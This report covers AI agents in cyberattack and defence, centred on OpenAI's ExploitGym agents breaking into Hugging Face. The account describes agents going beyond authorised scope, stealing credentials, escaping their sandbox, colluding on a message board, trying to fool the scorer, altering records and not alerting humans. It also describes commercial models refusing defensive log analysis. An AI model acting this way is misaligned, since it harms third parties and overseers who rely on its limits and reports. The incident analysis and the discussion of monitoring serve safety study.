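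Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to information from its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said the agents did not reach its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it blocked Cathedral's access the same day, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. In Anthropic's view, Cathedral exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

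The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral was allowed to do this. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws and follow certain rules. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Anthropic said Cathedral broke those rules, while Cathedral said it followed the standards of security research. If the agents attacked a supplier's systems, Anthropic's bounty could not have authorised the attack, just as Maria's contract could not cover the payment firm.

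Cathedral is the only source for how autonomous its agents were. People at Cathedral directed the agents to attack Anthropic, but it is unclear how much they helped after that. Anthropic's records could show what the agents opened and when, but probably not whether an agent or a person decided to open it. The twelve hours may not include preparation, which could have taken much longer. Both companies also have reasons to favour their own version, since Cathedral benefits if its agents look powerful and Anthropic benefits if the breach looks small.

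Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to corporate systems is a huge problem for everyone. If he is right, Cathedral's success reflects a common weakness in business software more than it reflects Anthropic's security in particular.

### What the companies can see

Each account of how much people directed an attack depends on what its source could observe:

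| Attack | What people are known or thought to have decided | Source of this information |
|---|---|---|
| Silent Lynx | Instructions during the operation | CloudSEK, from an exposed server |
| 2025 espionage campaign | Targets and approvals at later stages | Anthropic, from records of Claude's use |
| Taiwan | Probably the first targets and objectives | Dream, from the attackers' files, and the ministry's investigation |
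| Cathedral | The target; later decisions unclear | Cathedral |
| Unit 42's case | One initial instruction | Unit 42, from an exposed server |

A model's developer has the best view of the prompts, but only for its own model. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only how the espionage campaign used Claude. It thinks the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior" across the most advanced models, but offers no evidence about the others. It also found signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams, whose activities it could not follow unless they also used Claude. The group in Mexico used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company's records would have covered the whole attack.

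If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no developer has a record of the prompts. Investigators then depend on the victim's logs or the attacker's mistakes. That makes careful attackers harder to study, and the known cases may overstate how often operators leave their files exposed. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd described the attack in Taiwan as only "the first one we've heard about".

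Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic reportedly banned the accounts behind the Mexican attack, but VPNCentral's writer could find no public statement about the case on either Anthropic's or OpenAI's website. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, compared with one for the espionage report. Because a company can report on one group in detail or on many at once, this difference does not measure growth in misuse. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts seven incidents in 2026 and concludes that near-autonomous attacks are now an "operational reality". Seven cases are enough to establish that such attacks happen, but not how common they are or how often they succeed, since nobody publishes the number of failed attempts.

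The published cases may also involve unusually skilled operators. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that attackers who use AI varied widely in sophistication, depending on what they already knew. An agent that works well for an expert who has spent weeks adjusting its harness may be much less useful to a beginner.

An attacker's intent is harder to establish than their actions. A claim that an attack is an authorised test could come from an honest tester or a spy. Investigators can look at who the targets are, whether the attacker copies more data than a test would need, and what happens to that data. They can also ask the target whether it hired anyone, which is often the quickest way to expose a false claim of permission, but the target usually can't tell them who the attacker works for. Anthropic may have good evidence that the attackers it reported were working for the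 Chinese state, but it hasn't published enough for others to judge.

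## Competitions and deployments that show AI agents as defenders

AI agents now help defenders repair software before anyone attacks it. If an attacker gets in anyway, the agents also help defenders notice the intrusion, shut the attacker out and work out what happened.

Suppose the online shop that hired Maria lets customers attach photos to their reviews, and the program that reads the photos has a flaw. Repairing it takes five steps:

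1. Someone finds a suspicious piece of code.
2. They confirm the flaw by making a photo file that crashes the program. Until they do, it may be a false alarm.
3. They write a patch, which is a change to the code that removes the flaw.
4. They test the patch. The file should no longer crash the program, and ordinary photos should still work.
5. The shop installs the new version, as does every other company that uses the program.

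If an attacker finds the flaw first, the shop's security software may produce alerts, but it also produces alerts about harmless activity every day. Someone has to triage them, or decide which need attention. The shop then cuts off the intruder and uses its logs to work out which files the intruder opened and which passwords it took. A mistake at this stage could leave a stolen password in use.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

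DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 to see whether software could find and repair flaws by itself. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, explains that the rules banned human help during the contest. Teams scored points for finding flaws, proving that they existed and patching them correctly. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the competition, says that the organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects written in the programming languages C and Java.

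In the August 2025 final, seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. Early news stories give 77 and 61 percent for the final because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70. These totals count a flaw if any of the seven systems found it, so a company using only one system should expect a lower score.

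The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this figure also covers smaller successes, such as proving that a flaw exists, so it isn't the average cost of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, with $82,000 going to language models and the rest to other computing.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and 6 in C. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones, CyberScoop reported. This is surprising because they did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. If they patched real C flaws at the same rate as the planted flaws they found, about 80 percent, the chance of failing on all six would be less than one in 10,000. The real C flaws were probably harder to fix, so scores on planted flaws may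 overstate how well the systems patch real flaws in C.

One big advantage of a competition as evidence is that the organisers know where they planted the flaws, so they can count the ones that every system missed. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in ordinary software, so a company whose agent has found 1,000 of them can't tell whether 100 or 10,000 remain.

### Flaws found and flaws patched

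Companies were already using agents on ordinary software by then. In November 2024 Google said that its agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, and that SQLite's developers had fixed it the same day. In October 2025 Google said that another agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had reviewed each one first.

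The numbers grew much larger in 2026. In April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly, so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. After a month, these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

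The partners' totals are hard to check, because publishing the details of a flaw before people have installed the patch would help attackers. Anthropic also sells access to its models and benefits when they look useful. Its figures for open-source software are better evidence, because outside security firms reviewed many of the findings. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 23,019 possible flaws. This is what had happened by 22 May to the ones it rated high or critical:

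| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Reviewers assessed them | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed they were real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers agreed they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported them to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched them | 75 |

(The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on without a review, because some maintainers preferred to receive reports immediately.)

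About 91 percent of the 1,752 assessed flaws were real, which is impressive for software that many people had already examined. However, Mythos Preview had overstated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones, so only 62 percent of the assessed flaws were both real and high or critical. Anthropic used these rates to predict that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. This prediction is sound only if the assessed flaws resemble the rest, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose them. If the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the true number would be lower.

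Patching went much more slowly. Maintainers had fixed only 14 percent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the rate at 6 percent because it includes less serious flaws. By its count, maintainers of 281 projects had received 1,596 reports and patched 97. It also calculates that less than one percent of all the discovered flaws had been patched, but this figure includes thousands of findings that the maintainers had never heard about, so it reflects the backlog of findings awaiting review more than the maintainers' speed.

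Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number. Many reports were still new, and security researchers usually give developers 90 days before they publish a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some patches. Many maintainers are volunteers who already had too much to do, and a few asked Anthropic to slow down. A high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The count is more than six months old, so the 14 percent is not an estimate of the share that maintainers will eventually fix.

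Companies can fix flaws faster when the code is their own. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that is worse than Mythos Preview at finding difficult flaws. For these customers, having someone with the time and authority to change the code probably mattered more than having the best model.

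### How Hugging Face noticed the intruder

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented case of AI helping to defend against a real attack. Hugging Face's security software collects records from many systems, and a language model picks out the ones that look serious. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says this system first detected the attack.

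The system worked less well than this suggests. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* explains that the software connected the warning signs but failed to get the attention of the people on duty. Evron, who hosted a briefing by Hugging Face staff, also notes in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* that the alerts had the wrong level of urgency. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says instead that nothing connected the signs during the attack. Kaspersky's version fits better with Hugging Face's own disclosure, and ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) agrees with it. The AI seems to have connected the events but rated them too low to wake anyone up.

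The delay mattered because the agents took about two thirds of their recorded actions at the weekend, according to noze's daily counts. The actions began early on Thursday 9 July and ended on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face said on the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that people noticed it on the Monday. Its defences had blocked many attempts over several days, and Kaspersky criticises the company for ignoring the resulting alerts.

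Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. Any company could make the same change without AI.

Some outside evidence suggests that the response itself worked. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that after its own investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had contained the attack without knowing who was behind it.

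### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

After stopping the agents, Hugging Face reconstructed what they had done. It had obtained some of their logs from an outside machine they had used as a base, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The team matched these logs with records from its own systems, recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Few victims get the attacker's logs, so other companies may not be able to reconstruct an attack as completely, even with the same AI tools.

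Hugging Face gave the records to AI agents, which put the events in order, listed the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from false trails. They also helped decode hidden data. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team eventually identified. A company that stopped there would have left the other three quarters unchanged, and anyone who had them could have got back in.

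Hugging Face says this analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. According to Evron, staff said at the briefing that the whole response would have taken weeks without coding agents. Both comparisons are estimates, since nobody did the same work by hand, but they are plausible. One person spending a minute on each action would need about 290 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Ten people could finish in under a week if they didn't have to reread anything.

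The first analysis took hours, but Hugging Face published its full account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), two weeks after the attack ended.

The intruding agents' logs also mixed real commands with long passages of reasoning and results the agents had made up, as language models sometimes do. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a report on the incident that was reviewed by Hugging Face's team, says in a piece for SANS that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell scattered test code from real malicious software. Rebuilding is expensive, but it can be safer than relying on an account of the attack pieced together from unreliable evidence. The AI agents that analysed the logs could also make things up, so it was important to match the logs against Hugging Face's own records.

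Even a careful reconstruction can't prove that nothing else happened. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five datasets connected with the test they were taking, and that no public model or dataset had changed. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls such results "bounded findings". Even if the logs show no large transfer of data, a small amount may have left, or data may have left by a route the logs don't cover. Hugging Face had hired outside specialists to help, but noze points out that when the company published its account, no outside investigator had publicly confirmed it.

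### Safeguards that refused to help

Hugging Face first used two commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, to analyse its attack logs. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the models "refused a large part of that work". Because one company made both models, the case doesn't show that every commercial model would have refused.

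The team switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attack data, including stolen passwords that might still work, inside the company. That would be a good reason to use a local model even if the commercial ones had handled the requests.

Evron concluded from this that companies can't reliably defend themselves without open-weight models. Hugging Face recommends that companies choose and test such a model before they need it, but says that it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), which appeared on its website within days, explains how to choose and test one. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it benefits if companies follow this advice, but the advice is sensible anyway because preparing a spare model is a small burden compared with a long delay during an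 attack.

AI companies have tried to solve the problem by checking who the user is. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards, and OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. This is the right thing to check, but a company that applies in the middle of an attack may have to wait for approval. Lee argues that "an exception process is not a fallback", and he is right about companies that haven't applied in advance, though those that already have approval are in a much better position.

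Removing the safeguards for everyone would help attackers more than it would help Hugging Face, which quickly found another model. In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 from making progress on any attack. Attackers can switch to open-weight models too, but these have been some months behind the best closed models, which gives defenders time to patch.

### Whether agents favour attackers or defenders

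The main argument that agents favour attackers is that attackers lose little when an agent's attempt fails. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that many criminals already expect most of their attempts to fail and need only a few successes to make a profit. An agent can therefore be useful to them without being an expert hacker. Kaspersky gives the example of a person who tries five ways into a system while an agent tries five hundred. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of working, the person would get in about 5 percent of the time and the agent more than 99 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since one good defence can stop hundreds of them, but in the attack on Hugging Face the agents got in even though most of their 17,600 actions failed.

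The attack would still be too expensive for many criminals, though a government could afford it. The briefing that Evron hosted put the cost at about $100,000. AISI's tests suggest that simpler attacks cost far less, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over a simulated company network for $168.

An agent's failed attempts also make it easier to notice. Kaspersky recommends treating hundreds of failed logins on four different systems within ten minutes as a sign of attack, because a legitimate user rarely produces them. Lee and Evron both suggest planting fake passwords and fake servers, which honest users have no reason to touch. An agent that tries everything it finds is likely to try these too. But some honest customers now use agents whose normal activity looks like an attack, so the alerts may become harder to interpret.

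Patching is a harder problem for defenders because a patch shows attackers exactly where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed it is still vulnerable. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which supplies the patches, shows that an agent can use patches to build attacks. Researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so that people have time to install it. If an agent can work out the details from the patch, this delay protects users much less than it used to.

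False reports slow the process down further. Anthropic had outside firms check most of the serious flaws it reported, but many people send maintainers whatever their AI tool produces. If Anthropic had sent out all 6,202 reports that Mythos Preview rated high or critical without checking them, about 580 would have been wrong even at 91 percent accuracy, and volunteers would have had to work out which ones. Volunteers also receive worse reports from other tools, which take time away from the real flaws.

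Anthropic expects defenders to come out ahead in the long run, because developers will be able to catch flaws before they release their software. This is plausible for code, since a developer can run an agent on a new program before attackers see it, and one good patch protects everyone who installs it. But many break-ins don't need a flaw in the code. noze argues that ordinary configuration mistakes, in particular a shared account with far too many permissions, did more damage at Hugging Face than unknown flaws did. A program that scans code would not have found that account. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* proposes that defenders run attacking agents against their own systems. Those agents might have found the account, as long as they stayed within their scope.

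For now, agents probably help organisations that control their own code, install patches within days and monitor alerts at all hours, but they probably make things worse for volunteer projects and for companies that take months to update. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare how long a fix takes to reach users with how long attackers take to exploit the same flaw. Anthropic's figures only follow a flaw until a maintainer writes the patch, and most users remain at risk until they install it.

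## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

The agents were taking the ExploitGym test inside OpenAI when they broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, it guessed that the attacker had used a harness built for security research. It had already reported the break-in to the police.

Three accounts together cover most of what happened. Hugging Face's describes the actions on its own servers. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August covers the two months before the intrusion and the company's response. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, studied how the agents reasoned and worked together. The accounts mostly agree about the events but put different weight on the agents' motives. (All times below are in UTC.)

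### Messages between agents in May and June

OpenAI's sandboxes got software packages from an internal server that ran a program called Artifactory. Agents in separate sandboxes shared the same login for it.

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to make the Artifactory server fetch the files, failed, and accidentally left a file of its own there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and deliberately left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May other agents found such notes and added more, turning the server into a message board. They could use it with the login OpenAI had given them, without breaking into anything.

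By 26 May agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with the help of information from the board.

Some agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials more than six weeks before the July intrusion, so the practice did not begin with ExploitGym. On 13 May, one agent tried to find a file using an access token, a kind of password, that a user had exposed online. On 26 May, agents found six exposed tokens and used them to set up a program on Hugging Face that relayed their web traffic. These agents were doing unrelated work, and OpenAI has found no evidence that their actions led to the July intrusion.

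On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found another flaw, made themselves administrators of Artifactory and created a permanent account. Over the following week they used this access to run their own commands on the server.

### The missed warnings

According to OpenAI's blog post on the incident, an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

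On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. The staff who responded traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The next alert came on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents caused an Artifactory outage. This time the responders found the unauthorised account and concluded that someone had gained an administrator's powers. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. They then built a fresh copy of the server, which also wiped the message board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

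OpenAI says the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. Two groups of its staff had seen agents exchanging messages by then. Without that information, the leaders treated the problem as a flaw in a server. They closed the flaw and then gave the same kind of agents the same test, with the same impossible tasks. The earliest runs that the investigators examined started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

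The decision of 27 June looks worst in hindsight, because the responders already understood much of what was happening. In their defence, an agent that scans a network during a hacking test may look like it is doing its job. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The company also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, although a monitor developed after an incident is likely to do well on that incident. An alert is also of limited use if the people who receive it let the run continue, as they did on 27 June. A new rule may therefore matter more. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

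### How a request for help grew into a break-in

When testing resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. One had to exploit a flaw in part of a program, but the program discarded that part's output, so the agent concluded that the flaw could never lead it to the flag.

The agent had noticed that other agents were using the same server and could see the names of folders it created. Late on 8 July it made a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Some agents had started a message board a few hours earlier, but the new one quickly became the main one. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it within three hours.

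Those agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task from information that ExploitGym's creators had published. One of them confirmed that a calculated flag matched a real one. The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read in the ExploitGym paper that a scorer also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, and they wrongly assumed that OpenAI ran this check. They spent the next several days looking for ways around it, which OpenAI says did nothing to improve their scores.

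On the morning of 9 July, a second agent, with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, took over the founder's work. It handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It planned to replace the practice target with an easier one, tamper with the records of a run, or interfere with the scoring.

Some experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them, so coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen a calculated flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. When one such agent hesitated, another urged it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". The hesitant agent's reasoning suggests that it decided to go ahead, but the investigators did not confirm that it did.

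Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for reaching other sites. They did not breach Modal's own platform. In its reconstruction, Hugging Face counts this takeover as the first stage of the attack, according to the passage that Schneier quotes. That is why its record begins on 9 July, two days before the agents ran any commands on Hugging Face's servers.

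Meanwhile, the board's founder had found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at the related CyberGym test, and had asked whether anyone had a Hugging Face login. On 10 July an agent found working user credentials in a public dataset, 14 by OpenAI's count, and posted them for everyone.

### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

Early on 11 July the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server reveal private information. At 04:38 the server revealed information that included credentials for the company's internal systems. After another agent repeated the method and shared it, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. At 16:07 one of them got a Hugging Face server to run its commands. Within 13 more hours the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of connected machines.

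About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The board's users were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, most of which never found it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90 percent took part.

According to OpenAI, the agents:

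- ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and took full control of at least one machine;
- collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging service;
- downloaded four private code repositories;
- copied private data, including a 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account.

On 13 July the agents also used a stolen key to edit one of Hugging Face's private repositories and propose a code change, which they labelled as temporary diagnostics. The change never reached the company's products.

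The attack had already weakened considerably by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. The remaining agents kept taking data until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* puts their time inside the company's systems at about two and a half days, which matches the timestamps in OpenAI's report. It's unclear how much further the attack would have gone if the coordinators had kept running.

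Agents on the board called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", but their coordination was uneven. They developed rules for claiming a piece of work, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, received none and carried on. Another ignored repeated requests to stop clogging a shared queue. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, after which some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Even so, Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even in a very long run.

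### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

By then, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to become administrators again. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and OpenAI's staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took full control of a machine outside their sandbox. This serious breach of OpenAI itself has received much less attention than the one at Hugging Face.

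On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI learned of its role when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials. Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first command ran on a Hugging Face server, and it might have taken longer if Hugging Face had investigated less thoroughly.

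On 21 July, OpenAI said that it was responsible and that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" (OpenAI, 2026). A week later, it added that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and had used two of those accounts only to read data.

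### The models and their instructions

About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on that research prototype, and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The prototype is about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The investigators believe that it was not a "helpful-only" model and that OpenAI had not built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its cyber classifiers.

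Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agent had used the board, 122 (about 10 percent) came from GPT-5.6 Sol. If only 5 percent of the attackers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, its agents may have been less willing to join than the other model's. This comparison is rough because the two models' agents may have run at different times or with different budgets. Some GPT-5.6 Sol agents certainly took part in full. One ran its own code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. It would therefore be wrong to blame the attack on an experimental model alone.

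Each agent had instructions to attack its target using only the specified flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. One noted in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." These instructions were clearer about scope than the prompts in Anthropic's incidents.

OpenAI did not tell the agents to cooperate. But once they reached the board, they received requests and assignments from other agents and may have treated these as instructions. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training in teamwork could explain this. Even so, a message on the board couldn't give anyone permission to attack Hugging Face.

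### Why agents joined although they knew it was out of scope

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. The model labelled every reason that each agent gave, so most agents appear in several rows:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
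| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The first to run commands on a Hugging Face server reasoned that old logs might contain ideas nobody had tried, and that it had plenty of budget left to help others. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face might host the practice targets, which would let the agents swap in easier ones. It seemed to lose interest when the others found no sign of the targets there.

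As far as the investigators could tell, the agents did not mistake Hugging Face for part of the test. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often acknowledged that they or others were doing something unintended, and the investigators saw no case where an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was allowed. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

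Neither of the two facts in that argument is a good reason to attack Hugging Face. An agent can report that a task is impossible, and joining the attack was no more acceptable because others were already taking part. However, their participation may explain why so many agents joined so quickly. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a deadline of six minutes.

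At least one agent saw that another agent was probably responsible for some malicious datasets on Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious activity and refused to take part. Some others went further but still held back from certain actions. One chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but continued to use stolen credentials. Another had found a way to send email from the application on Modal and considered asking a researcher for access to a dataset. It first asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent accepted the veto. These agents could recognise a limit and stop at it, which makes it harder to excuse the rest of their behaviour as ignorance.

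We can't tell from this one refusal how common refusals were. Up to a tenth of the 533 agents did not join, but some of them may have been busy with other work. Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

None of the agents is known to have warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, while others saw no way to reach anyone. Some raised the alarm on the message board instead, as if the board were in charge. Because the agents had no obvious way to contact a person, and did not look for one, we can't tell from the incident whether they would have used a simple reporting channel. OpenAI could easily test this by adding one.

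### Whether the agents wanted solutions or the scorer

OpenAI first said that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Its technical report likewise describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. When their AI model had to choose one main motive for each of the 100 agents, it chose learning about the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or records of other attempts for about 30.

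The investigators' explanation fits the other evidence better. The agents could already calculate the flags, so an answer key would have helped them little. A complete attack using the intended flaw would have been more useful to steal, but no such attack exists for many of the tasks, and agents given those tasks could still try to fool the scorer. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved.

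The disagreement is also smaller than it appears. OpenAI's blog post of 26 August says that most of the agents already had the correct flag, and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of their beliefs about the scorer, which is close to what the investigators say. At least 86 of the 100 agents had both motives, since 97 wanted information about the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records. A record of someone else's attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it, so choosing a single main motive is partly arbitrary.

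Still, the difference matters for prevention. If the agents had only wanted answers, OpenAI could have removed much of the temptation by securing the answers. That would not have helped against agents that already had the answers and wanted to make their cheating look legitimate. Some agents also altered records of their own actions, mostly in small tests, and the reasons they gave were about the automated scorer, not human reviewers.

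All of this relies on the agents' chains of thought, but their behaviour also supports the investigators' account. Agents that cared only about finding their own solutions would have had little reason to risk their runs to learn how the scorer worked.

### What the investigators could and could not check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, they found that the set covered only a minority of the attack, and OpenAI later put the share at roughly 30 percent.

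For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for their authors. They traced 93 to the exact action that created them and found the probable author of six more. This is good evidence that the set is missing few of the board's users, though some agents also communicated elsewhere.

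The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, with about $400,000 of free access from OpenAI. The model produced more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that took time to notice. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

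GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to describe events from the attacking agents' point of view. Its write-up of the disguised code change at Hugging Face failed to say plainly that the change was deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators had to consider whether it might mislead them on purpose. They saw no sign that it did, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. The figure of 70,000 messages and files is fairly reliable because it comes mostly from simple text searches, but the figure of 700 attackers is less so because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

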